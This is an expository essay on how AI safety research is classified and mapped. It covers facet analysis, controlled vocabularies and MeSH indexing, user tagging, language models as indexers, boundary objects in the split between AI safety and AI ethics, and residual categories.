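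*AgentDoG* provides more evidence. Four language models from different developers judged whether an agent had behaved safely in each of 500 recorded runs, and they were unanimous on 273. That is poor agreement for a question with two answers, though one weak judge may explain much of the disagreement. One of the four was a QwQ model, and when the researchers tested a QwQ model separately on the same set, it recognised only 28% of the unsafe runs. People reviewed all 227 disputed runs and a fifth of the unanimous ones, and they agreed with the models on every unanimous run they checked.

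The researchers also tested how often models matched the reference labels, which came from a majority vote of the four models with human review of difficult cases. Their most accurate small model, trained on this taxonomy, chose the right risk source in 82% of cases, the right harm in 58% and the right failure mode in 32%. The best scores by general-purpose models were 42%, 38% and 22%. Guessing among 14 failure modes would be right about 7% of the time, so the trained model's labels carry some information. But if its errors on the three facets were unrelated, it would get all three right in only about 16% of cases.

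These figures compare machines with a reference, and two human experts might agree more often, but the difference between the facets is still informative. The source of a risk is often visible in the record, because the bad instruction came either from the user or from a web page. Naming the failure mode takes more judgment, because an agent that paid the wrong person may have planned badly, misused a tool, acted without permission, or done all three.

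A designer can reduce disagreement among coders by using fewer terms. *AgentDoG* already sorts its failure modes into two broad groups, failures in what the agent does and failures in what it says. Coders would presumably agree on these groups more often, but the descriptions would be less specific.

### Where the facets come from

Hjørland has a deeper objection to facet analysis, which would apply even if every coder agreed. He says its practitioners assume that logic or language supplies the basic terms, when those terms come from theories about the subject.

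His example is chemistry. The formula H₂O resembles a faceted description because it builds a compound out of simple parts, but chemists had to discover those parts by studying water, not by analysing the word "water". In antiquity, water was itself considered an element, along with earth, air and fire. Robert Boyle showed in 1661 that there were more elements, and Antoine Lavoisier published the first modern list in 1789. Classifiers can combine elements only after a science has supplied them, and where scientists disagree, classifiers have to take a side.

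Hjørland adds an argument from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that a new theory may change the meaning of old words and need new concepts. The existing facets would have no terms for those concepts. Hjørland also doubts that a term keeps the same meaning in every combination, the way a Meccano strip keeps its shape in every model.

The four facets for AI safety are open to this objection. Filing the probe under "deception" assumes that a model can deceive. A researcher who thinks that models only produce false sentences would file the same work under errors. "Loss of control" makes sense to people who expect future systems to pursue their own goals. The scheme also has no facet for the people affected, so the harm study is filed under "social harm" with no record of its main finding, which was about which groups the chatbot hurt. A scholar of AI ethics might have made the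 people affected the first facet.

The MIT database has the same problem. Its entity facet records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, which assumes that the two are separate causes. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks come from people and systems acting together. They put these under "other", along with cases where the source named no cause.

Vickery, defending facet analysis, denied that classifiers invent their categories in advance, and insisted in 1959 that they must begin with the literature of the subject. This is a good rule, but Hjørland points out that Vickery did not explain how to derive categories from that literature. Mills, another defender, claimed that Jason Farradane, who worked upwards from individual terms, reached much the same schemes as the facet analysts. This would be strong evidence for facet analysis if true, but Hjørland found no study that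 supports it.

A better reply is that the objection applies to every classification. Hjørland accepts that new theories cause trouble for enumerative schemes too, so his argument gives no reason to go back to a tree. It does count against the belief that any set of facets is neutral or permanent. He also grants that sorting terms into logical categories helps people notice missing ones, and concludes that the method needs support from evidence, history and a clear purpose.

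The development of the MIT taxonomies shows how far evidence can correct a theory. Slattery and colleagues took two published schemes, tried to classify the risks with them, and revised the categories until they fitted. They acknowledge that the starting scheme influences how they see the risks. The causal taxonomy still divides risks by timing and by whether the cause was deliberate, as did its source, a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI becomes dangerous. The domain taxonomy changed more. It began with six areas of harm from language models, none of which covered a system that pursues its own goals or fails. The team added a seventh domain for these risks, and it now holds 26% of the database, more than any other.

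## Controlled vocabularies, thesauri and user tags

Facets help only if people use the same word for the same idea, and people left to choose their own words rarely do. A reader who looks for "steerability" will miss papers that someone else filed under "alignment". Librarians therefore compile controlled vocabularies, which are agreed lists of indexing terms with one preferred term for each concept. The facet terms in Physics Subject Headings form such a list.

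### How rarely two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously chose for objects in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. The researchers then simulated systems that recognise only the designer's favourite word for each object, and these failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

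A better word would not solve the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers have seven words for getting a model to do what its developers want. "Alignment" is the favourite of 30% of them, "steerability" of 20%, and each of the other five words of 10%. The probability that two researchers favour the same word is then 0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.18. A search engine that recognises only "alignment", the best single choice, misses the favourite word of 70% of researchers. Adding "steerability" and one of the other five words raises its coverage from 30% to 60%, and recognising all seven covers everyone.

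Furnas and colleagues recommended this remedy, which they called aliasing. Patrick Durusau, who blogs about indexing, quotes their finding that rich lists of aliases can raise success rates threefold to fivefold.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. Synonyms lower recall because a search for one word misses papers that use another. Ambiguous words lower precision because a search also returns papers that use the word in a different sense.

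Suppose an archive holds ten papers on aligning language models. Six use "alignment" and four use only "steerability". Nine other papers use "alignment" for matching DNA sequences, and another uses "steerability" for vehicles.

| Search | Papers found | Relevant papers found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "alignment" | 15 | 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| "alignment" or "steerability" | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
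| The same, but without "sequence" | 11 | 9 | 82% | 90% | 86% |

The last search removes eight of the nine DNA papers but also loses a relevant paper about a model that designs protein sequences. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives a result closer to the lower of the two.

A searcher in a real archive can calculate precision by reading the results, but recall is harder to calculate. Golder and Huberman point out in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems* that synonyms make it impossible to know how many relevant items a query missed.

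The 2025 edition of the "Shallow Review", a yearly survey of technical AI safety research, ran into both problems. Its methodology page describes a systematic arXiv search for "alignment", from which the team had to filter out papers on sequence indexing. The page also notes "steerability" as a competing term among academics. Elsewhere, it lists the search terms as "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability". The two accounts don't quite match, because a search for "AI alignment" should return few papers about sequences. The narrower phrase would also miss a paper that mentions only "aligned language models".

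The team also collected every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. This finds work regardless of its wording, but it favours people the team already knew.

### What a thesaurus entry contains

A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records synonyms and the relations between terms. The following entry for "scalable oversight" is an illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | Scalable oversight |
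| Scope note | Ways of supervising AI systems whose answers or actions people cannot reliably check unaided. For watching deployed systems for signs of harm, use "runtime monitoring". |
| Use for | Scalable supervision; superhuman oversight |
| Broader term | Human oversight |
| Narrower terms | Debate (AI training); iterated amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| Related terms | AI control; eliciting latent knowledge; weak-to-strong generalisation |

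The scope note defines what the term covers and refers readers to other entries for neighbouring topics. The "Use for" field lists the term's aliases. Each alias also has its own short entry, so someone who looks up "scalable supervision" finds the instruction to use "scalable oversight" instead. The qualifier in "Debate (AI training)" distinguishes the training method from ordinary arguments about AI.

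As with subclasses in Dewey, a narrower term should be a kind of the broader one. Debate passes this test because every debate method of this sort is a way of supervising answers that people can't check. Related terms are for concepts that fail the test but that a reader may also want, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to find out what a model has learned but doesn't report.

The distinction between narrower and related terms affects what a search finds. PubMed, a search engine for medical literature, automatically includes narrower terms but not related ones. If a database of AI safety papers did the same, a search for "scalable oversight" would find the paper on the invented debate method from the first section, even if its abstract never used the phrase. The search would miss papers on weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's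 labels, if the thesaurus listed that topic as a related term. Some researchers would call it a kind of scalable oversight and list it as a narrower term, so the thesaurus editor has to decide for everyone who searches.

### How medicine admits a new heading

Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is the thesaurus that the US National Library of Medicine uses to describe biomedical articles and books. The 2026 edition has 31,110 headings. The 2018 edition had 28,939 headings and 116,909 terms in all, about four per heading, according to infoDOCKET's *What's New for 2018 MeSH (Medical Subject Headings)* (2017).

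Before the MeSH editors add a heading, they look at how indexers already describe the concept. If existing headings describe the literature precisely, the editors may decide that a new one is unnecessary. They also look for literary warrant, meaning enough publications on the concept to justify a heading. In an example from the National Library of Medicine's *Introduction to MeSH*, interest in one species of a genus doesn't justify headings for the other species while few people publish about them. The editors usually name a heading with the term most common among authors who write in English.

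Members of the public can also suggest headings. The National Library of Medicine's *User Suggestions for Medical Subject Headings* lists literary warrant, usefulness, understandability and "reproducibility in use" among the criteria. Reproducibility presumably means that different indexers would give the heading to the same articles. "AI alignment" has a large literature, but it might do badly on reproducibility because researchers disagree about what the term covers.

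The US National Library of Medicine releases new Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) once a year, usually in late November for the following year. For 2018 it added 474 headings, replaced 106 terms with more current ones and deleted seven. For 2022 it added 277 and updated 24, according to the MSK Library at a New York cancer centre. Supplementary records, a separate and much larger set of entries, change every weekday. Each year the library also revises old article records to match the new terminology. This takes work even for a large institution, and *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2025) announced a delay to the update for the 2026 headings.

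### How the indexing became automatic

Indexers used to read each article and choose 10 to 15 terms for it. In 2002 the library gave them a program, the Medical Text Indexer, that suggested headings. In 2011 the program became the first-line indexer for 14 journals, and by 2021 a fully automatic version covered 40% of the journals in MEDLINE, the library's main database (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026, *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*).

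The library completed the change in April 2022. By then it had accumulated a backlog that peaked at more than 850,000 articles. The National Library of Medicine (2024) reported in a public question session that it had typically taken one to three months for an article to get its headings and now took one day.

The 2022 version matched words against a dictionary and applied hundreds of hand-written rules. The word "patients", for example, produced the heading "humans", except in veterinary journals. In 2024 the library replaced it with MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of articles from 2007 to 2022. MTIX estimates which headings are likely from the title, abstract, journal and year. It can assign "hip fractures" to an article that mentions "hip and knee fractures", even though the two words are not adjacent.

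But the network needs many examples of a heading in use before it can assign it, and new headings lack them because people no longer index large numbers of articles by hand. The library therefore went back to matching words and writing rules for new headings. A thesaurus for AI safety would have the same difficulty with most of its terms, because the field has had little time to accumulate examples.

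### How well indexers agree

To judge how well a machine assigns index terms, one needs to know how well people do it. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, compared the terms assigned to 760 articles that had been indexed twice. Their measure divides the number of terms that both indexers chose by the number that at least one chose. If two indexers assign ten terms each and six are the same, there are 14 different terms, and the consistency is 6/14, or 43%.

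Consistency was 48.2% for main headings and 74.7% for check tags, a short list of standard terms such as "humans" and "male". *12 years on*, a later assessment of the library's software, reports both figures. Indexers also agreed more on central concepts than on peripheral ones. An article has no single correct indexing, so Funk and Reid did not conclude that half of the headings were wrong.

The library reports F1 scores for MTIX, measured against the headings that people chose. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) reports that the software scored 74% overall, compared with 58% for the rule-based program, and that it scored 87% on check tags. A consistency of *c* corresponds to an F1 of 2*c* ÷ (1 + *c*), so the human consistency of 74.7% on check tags converts to an F1 of about 86%. On these tags, the software agrees with people about as well as people agreed with one another four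 decades ago. The human figure for main headings converts to 65%, but this isn't comparable with the software's overall score of 74%, which includes easier categories.

Any difference from the human indexing counts as an error in these scores. To see how many were real errors, the library ran MTIX on 185 articles and asked indexers to examine each difference.

| Measure on 185 articles | Before the check | Disputed terms rated equal or better count as correct | Partly right terms also earn some credit |
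|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| Recall | 67% | 69% | 70% |

Only 12% of the extra terms were wrong, but nearly two-thirds of the missing terms were concepts MTIX had missed. A searcher can therefore trust most of the headings on an article but can't assume an article without a given heading is irrelevant. The library was checking its own system and had no plans to publish the details.

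Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications and concluded that MTIX isn't yet fully equivalent to human indexers. One publication found that MTIX had given the heading for the apple genus to 135 of 1,705 records in which "apple" was part of a name or a figure of speech. Others found that it often missed concepts in pharmacy and in research on intersex people. Pharmacy has only 26 headings of its own, against 145 for dentistry, so some of this poor coverage comes from the vocabulary rather than the software. People still check about a third of the articles.

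### Tags that users choose

A folksonomy is the vocabulary users create by tagging items with their own words. *Emergent Community Structure in Social Tagging Systems* (2008) describes it as an open-ended set of tags that can serve as a map of a site's contents. Users can add new terms without approval, and each item can have any number of tags.

In June 2005, Golder and Huberman collected all 19,422 bookmarks for 212 popular web pages on Delicious, a website where people saved and tagged bookmarks. Each tag's share of the tags on a page was usually almost constant after about 100 bookmarks.

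To explain this, Golder and Huberman used an old model of contagion. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first ball added changes the share of red from one half to either one third or two thirds. The hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point, so the share settles. But if the process starts again with a new urn, the share will settle at a different value.

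In the model, drawing a colour corresponds to copying an earlier user's tag, and Delicious did show people the most popular tags for a page. If copying were the whole explanation, the final shares would depend largely on who came first, and stability would be weak evidence that the tags were good. Golder and Huberman doubt that copying explains everything, because the shares of rarer tags also settled, and the site did not display those. They suggest that users also shared background knowledge, since many were technical people who saved technical pages, but their data can't separate this cause from copying.

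Free tagging does nothing to reduce the vocabulary problem, so one person writes "tv" and another "television". Experts also choose more specific words than novices. A dog expert says "beagle" where others say "dog", and an AI safety specialist might tag a paper "sparse autoencoders" where a newcomer writes "interpretability". Some tags, such as "toread", are useful mainly to the person who wrote them. Older items also lack tags that were introduced later. One user introduced a tag at about the 2,500th bookmark, and a search for that tag would find none of the earlier ones.

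LessWrong, a discussion forum where much informal work on AI safety appears, combines free tags with a controlled vocabulary. Users can create tags and apply them to other people's posts, as in a folksonomy. But each tag also has a page that users can edit, with a description that works as a scope note, and readers vote on how relevant the tag is to a post. Some tag names include qualifiers, as in "Debate (AI safety technique)". Moderators maintain a few broad core tags, including "AI". The Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers, runs on the same software.

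On Delicious, each person tagged their own copy of a page, and the site added up the results. On LessWrong, a post has one set of tags for everyone, so the votes of a few readers can determine where it appears. A shared set of tags is quick and keeps synonyms under control, but the stability that Golder and Huberman found after 100 bookmarks can't be assumed for posts that only a handful of people have tagged.

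Maps of the field also depend on these tags. The Shallow Review's team collected all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts tagged "AI", so they would miss a LessWrong safety post without that tag unless they found it another way.

### Language models as indexers

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test of language models at this job, a competition on the catalogue of TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Fourteen teams received the titles and abstracts of German and English records, and their systems had to propose up to 50 subject terms for each record from a list of 204,739. The organisers compared the proposals with the terms that librarians had assigned.

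On the full list of subjects, the best system found 49% of the librarians' terms in its first five suggestions and 57% in its first ten. Its precision in the first five was 26%, which understates its quality because a record with only three assigned terms can't yield a precision above 60% on five suggestions.

The winning system, Annif, came from the National Library of Finland's indexing toolkit and relied mainly on older machine-learning methods. It used a language model only to translate records and write extra training examples. A system from the German National Library used language models throughout, without training them on the catalogue. Several models suggested free-form keywords for each record. Another program then matched each keyword to the nearest term on the official list, acting as an automatic list of aliases, and a further model rated how relevant each term was.

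This system came fourth when the organisers compared its suggestions with the catalogue, but first when TIB's subject specialists judged the suggestions for 122 records. The specialists accepted 53% of its first five suggestions as correct and judged 74% to be at least technically correct, though sometimes irrelevant. Annif came fourth with the specialists. As in the MTIX check, some apparent errors were reasonable alternatives to the librarians' choices.

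D'Souza and colleagues still call the advantage of language models over traditional methods debatable. Their simple system, which gave GPT-4o the list of subjects and a careful prompt, ranked below the teams' entries and sometimes returned badly formed codes. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most teams used small ones, so the results don't show what the best models of 2026 could do. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) announces a second round focused on systems that need less energy and computing power.

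The Shallow Review is a more recent example from AI safety. Its team used language models to discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to research agendas. The models systematically missed some work, so people went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. The team also asked a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, with poor results. The models were better at sorting papers into existing classes than at deciding which classes should exist.

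### Cost, speed and who decides

| Approach | Cost | Speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained indexers with a thesaurus | High, for editors and for specialists who read each work | Often weeks or months per article; new terms about once a year | Editors choose the terms and indexers apply them |
| User tags | Low for the site, because users do the work | Immediate, for new terms too | Whoever tags, especially early users |
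| Software with a thesaurus | High at first, then low per article, plus human checking | About a day at the National Library of Medicine; slower for new terms | Editors choose the terms; past indexing and the model's training influence how the software applies them |

The case for automation depends on volume. TIB adds about 15,000 titles a month, which would be about 880 for each of its 17 subject specialists to index. AI safety is much smaller. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers for 2025 comes to about 25 a week, which one trained indexer could manage. The Shallow Review's team had more to sort, about 3,300 candidate links for one year. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in under four years, and they expect that making the list by hand will eventually stop being sensible.

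Software would also be most useful for new topics, where readers have the fewest other guides, but MTIX has no examples of these to learn from. The German National Library's method may help, because it matches keywords to the names of terms and could in principle use a heading on the day editors add it, though the competition did not test this.

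## Maps that several communities share, and the idea of a boundary object

A boundary object is something that several communities share and use differently while still cooperating over it. People often work together while understanding the same term differently. A thesaurus editor wants everyone to use one term for one concept, but few maps of a research field have an editor with the authority to settle what their terms mean.

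Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea of a boundary object in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley, California. Star later co-wrote *Sorting Things Out*.

### A museum whose contributors wanted different things

Annie Montague Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in 1908. She paid for the building, the staff and the expeditions, and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as director.

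Grinnell was working on a theory of how changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed exact records of which animals lived where, and when. Alexander wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped science would give their conservation work more authority. Trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop them hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls. The university's administrators valued the museum for the funds and prestige it brought.

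Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus, and they give two reasons why this museum succeeded. One is that Grinnell standardized methods by giving collectors detailed instructions for preserving and labelling specimens and for writing field notes. The instructions explained only how to collect, so collectors could follow them without learning any theory of evolution.

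Boundary objects are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They are loosely structured when several groups share them and more tightly structured when one group uses them. For example, everyone involved with Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology could recognise a specimen, but a trapper saw a skin to sell and Joseph Grinnell, the museum's director, saw evidence about the range of a subspecies.

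Star and Griesemer found four types, and say there are probably others:

| Type | What it is | Example from the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The museum's store of specimens |
| Ideal type | A description vague enough for everyone to use, which fits no single case exactly | The idea of a species |
| Coincident boundaries | A shared outline that each group fills with different contents | California: collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, while biologists' maps showed ecological zones |
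| Standardised form | A fixed way of recording information at scattered sites | The form that collectors filled in for each animal |

### Standards and umbrella terms

Unlike a standard, a boundary object doesn't require everyone to use it in the same way. The collectors' form shows that one thing can be both a standard and a boundary object. Collectors all had to fill it in the same way so that Grinnell could compare the records. But a collector could treat the completed form as a contribution to conservation while Grinnell treated it as data for his theory, and neither had to persuade the other.

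The invented misuse benchmark from the first section is similar. Everyone has to run its tasks the same way for the scores to be comparable. But a company might use the score to decide whether to release a model, and a researcher might use it to compare training methods. They could share the benchmark and still disagree about how much danger a given score indicates.

An umbrella term names many activities without necessarily organising them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for all technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial. Two people can both work on responsible AI without using each other's results.

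### Star's correction

Many later writers called anything a boundary object if different people understood it differently. By that test, almost anything qualifies, including a national flag. The blog post *19 star this is not boundary object* (2011) compares this to how careless writers reduce the sociological theory of "risk society" to the claim that the world is dangerous. Star also worried that the term "boundary object" was being used too loosely.

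Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept*, the French version of an essay she also published in English, says that the original idea of a boundary object had three components. The first is interpretive flexibility, meaning that groups can understand the object differently. The second is that the object's structure comes from the information and working arrangements the groups need. The third is that groups move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own more exact versions. She complains that most writers have concentrated on interpretive flexibility alone.

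This answers the objection that the concept fits almost anything, but it makes the concept harder to apply, because showing that something is a boundary object requires finding the work that people do with it. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online guide, similarly concludes from Star's essay that it is more productive to study the context around an object as well as how people interpret it.

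### One article in six fields

In *Scientific publications as boundary objects*, Åström, Hammarfelt and Hansson apply the concept to research articles. Researchers read an article for its findings, while evaluators count it and its citations to judge its authors or their university. Because citation habits differ between fields, evaluators have to decide which field an article belongs to before they can compare it fairly with others.

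The example is a 2012 article on entrepreneurship research, which Åström co-wrote with two colleagues for the journal *Research Policy*.

| Basis for the classification | Fields |
|---|---|
| The authors' own fields | Business administration; entrepreneurship research; innovation studies; bibliometrics and information studies |
| The journal's class in Web of Science, a citation database | Management; planning and development |
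| The journal's class in the SCImago ranking | Business, management and accounting; decision sciences; engineering |
| The article's class in SwePub, Sweden's national publication database | Information studies; interdisciplinary social sciences |

Åström and his co-authors count at least six fields in all. SwePub does not class the article under business, although it is about entrepreneurship. They think this is because SwePub's classes reflect where the authors worked and which journal published the article. The same three authors also wrote a similar article for an entrepreneurship journal, where the first author listed an entrepreneurship research centre as his workplace. SwePub classed that article under business and dropped information studies.

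Such differences can affect funding. Sweden distributed some university funding based on publication and citation counts, with extra weight for certain domains. One highly cited social science article brought in more than 5% of Stockholm University's total allocation, so moving it to a field with more citations could have changed that amount considerably.

Åström and colleagues chose their example because they knew it would be hard to classify, so it shows how far classifications can diverge but not how often they do. The disagreement between databases is also only interpretive flexibility. The better reason for calling an article a boundary object is that researchers and evaluators depend on each other's work. Researchers write the articles, evaluators turn them into scores, and the scores partly determine how much money the researchers' universities receive. The cooperation is uneasy because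 an author may face conflicting demands from the two groups and has to resolve them alone.

### Whether "AI safety" is a boundary object

On Star's account, three things would have to be true for "AI safety", or a map of it, to be a boundary object:

- Several communities recognise it as the same thing.
- Each community gives it a more exact form for its own work.
- The communities do some work together through it, without first agreeing on what it means.

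If only the first two are true, "AI safety" is an umbrella term.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier study by the same pair, gives evidence of how much the term covers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They kept 383 that cited a clear need for safe AI as a motive and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

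They sorted these papers by eight kinds of risk, with some papers counting under more than one. The largest group, with 110 papers, was about noisy or unusual data. Lack of monitoring, which includes the problem that nobody understands how a system works, had 72. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, had 20, including the papers on AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They also mapped which words occur together and found four clusters, each of which they match with an established concern:

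- Human and social concerns resemble the protection of the public in aviation and medicine.
- Safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without breaking set limits, resembles control theory.
- Supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, resembles reliability engineering.
- Attacks on AI systems and defences against them resemble cybersecurity.

The choice of search words makes this conclusion more likely, because engineers often use the word "robust" and a search for it will find many papers on engineering problems. The match is also based on similar topics rather than on evidence that AI researchers use the methods of aviation safety or cite its literature. Only 7 of the 383 papers tested systems in the real world, whereas such testing is routine in aviation. The review also predates most of the work on large language models and leaves out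 forums such as LessWrong.

It shows that researchers with very different aims say they are making AI safe, and that each group defines that goal exactly, for example as a mathematical limit on errors or a test against attacks. It doesn't show that these groups use one another's results.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the expected figure was 21.5%.

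The division is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five links, so ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. Roytburg and Miller also warn that a few people connect the two camps, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. (Their abstract gives this as 5% of papers, but their data are for authors.) With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between safety and ethics.

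Co-authorship is also a poor test for a boundary object, because boundary objects are meant to let people cooperate without working that closely. Trappers supplied Grinnell's museum without writing papers with him. A better test would be whether researchers in one camp use what the other produces.

The 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh comes closer to answering this. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 of the papers. It scored each one from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The scores put each paper in one of four groups:

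| Group | Papers | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total | Little or no discussion of the other field |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | The concerns of both fields appear side by side, with little debate between them |
| Critical bridging | 59 | The paper debates the other field's positions and builds on them |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | The paper rejects the other field's approach |

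The numbers for the three small groups are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

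The 95.4% is also less striking than it looks, because any paper on another subject is labelled as disengaged, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. They also don't compare the two fields with other neighbouring fields, where most papers may ignore each other too. Still, 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "AI safety" organises much work between them.

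Some narrower topics are better candidates for boundary objects. For example, both fields study how to make AI systems understandable, but ethics researchers mostly ask whether people affected by a decision get a useful explanation, while safety researchers mostly ask what happens inside the model. The topic is like the two kinds of map of California, which share an outline but differ in their contents.

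Value alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values, comes closest to meeting the third condition. Methods for learning what people want appear in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontation papers, but in only 10% of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers use a safety method to work on an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Some confrontation papers argue that nobody can combine conflicting values into one target. Both groups work on the same problem without agreeing on what it is. Safety and ethics do not meet on the engineering topics that fill the 2025 review. For example, none of the bridging or confrontation papers deal with robustness against attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

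Compartmentalised coexistence may also deserve more credit than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give it. They worry that problems involving both fairness and alignment will go unnoticed if separate teams handle the two areas. But Grinnell's museum worked through a similar division of labour. The teams need to pass things between them, as collectors passed specimens to Grinnell, and a score for a paper's text can't show whether they do.

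### Whether the maps are boundary objects

Some maps of AI safety have the form of a boundary object. The MIT database of AI risks is a repository, so researchers who study discrimination and those who study loss of control can both take entries from it without agreeing on which risk matters more. The overlapping circles of the Singapore Consensus are vague enough to serve as an ideal type.

AI safety as a whole doesn't have coincident boundaries, however. Collectors and biologists filled in the map of California differently, but they accepted the same state border. The three conceptions of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe differ on where the field's border lies.

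On Star's account, a map needs more than the right form to be a boundary object, and none of the three studies looked at how people use a map. Star and Griesemer had letters and field notes showing what the museum's contributors did with their specimens. A comparable study would follow a map in use. It might find that a foundation invites proposals under one of the map's headings, and that applicants and reviewers understand the heading differently but still manage to choose projects together. That would be good evidence that the map is a boundary object.

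### Who defines the shared object

The participants in the museum's cooperation had unequal power. Alexander hired and fired the staff and approved the expeditions. Collectors who wanted payment or scientific recognition had to meet Grinnell's requirements. Critics often object that the word "cooperation" hides this kind of power. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object is always partly an exercise of dominance, according to the encyclopedia entry *boundary object*.

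Star and Griesemer had already conceded part of the point. They wrote that their account had a managerial bias, because the university kept the museum managers' records in one archive while the collectors' records were scattered. They also listed coercion and silencing among the other ways of dealing with conflicting views. Boundary objects are therefore for situations in which people can walk away. Grinnell, for example, had to keep his instructions simple enough that collectors would go on following them. This is a fair reply, but it only covers where the concept applies, so who gains most from the arrangement has to be a separate question.

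Some people have much more influence than others over how AI safety is defined. Companies write their own safety policies, while people harmed by a chatbot usually have no say in them. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among ethics researchers that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from present harms. The 2026 study found that 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers confront the other field. This finding would fit a dispute over who sets the agenda, but the study did not examine funding, so it can't show whether money is the cause.

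A shared map can also lose its flexibility. In a passage Moore quotes, Star says that people, often administrators or regulators, try over time to standardise a boundary object and make its loose and exact versions equivalent. A government that turned the Singapore diagram into a fixed list of fundable topics would be doing this. According to King, of the University of Maryland, Star expected the new standard to produce residual categories for whatever doesn't fit, and these categories to require new boundary objects.

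## Residual categories and invisible work

Classification schemes usually put things that fit no other class in a residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. In practice people use them more loosely. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists labels from survey forms that include "don't know", "refused to answer" and "none of the above", and only some of these indicate a fault in the scheme.

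Some of the best-documented examples come from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose history Bowker and Star trace in *Sorting Things Out*. In the mid-nineteenth century, Parisian officials put more than 10% of deaths under "other causes". The ICD's early editors spread several residual classes across the list. The French statistician Jacques Bertillon estimated that, combined, these classes would hold over half of the deaths in Paris in 1900.

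### Why things end up under "other"

A large residual class can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Reason | Medical example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded enough detail | A doctor writes "bronchitis" without saying whether it is acute or chronic | Better records |
| The thing is too new | Early cases of AIDS | A new class |
| It fits two classes | Lupus, which can attack several organs, in a list arranged by part of the body | A rule for choosing |
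| It fits no named class | A single case of plague, in a list that names only common diseases | A broader class, or an exception for important rarities |
| The scheme has no terms for it | A patient who sells his prescribed drugs to buy food | A new facet |

When records lack detail, most cases can end up in a residual category. In one set of Berlin figures from around 1900, doctors reported 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis and 12,844 of bronchitis with no further description. The unspecified class held 88% of the cases, although the two precise classes already existed.

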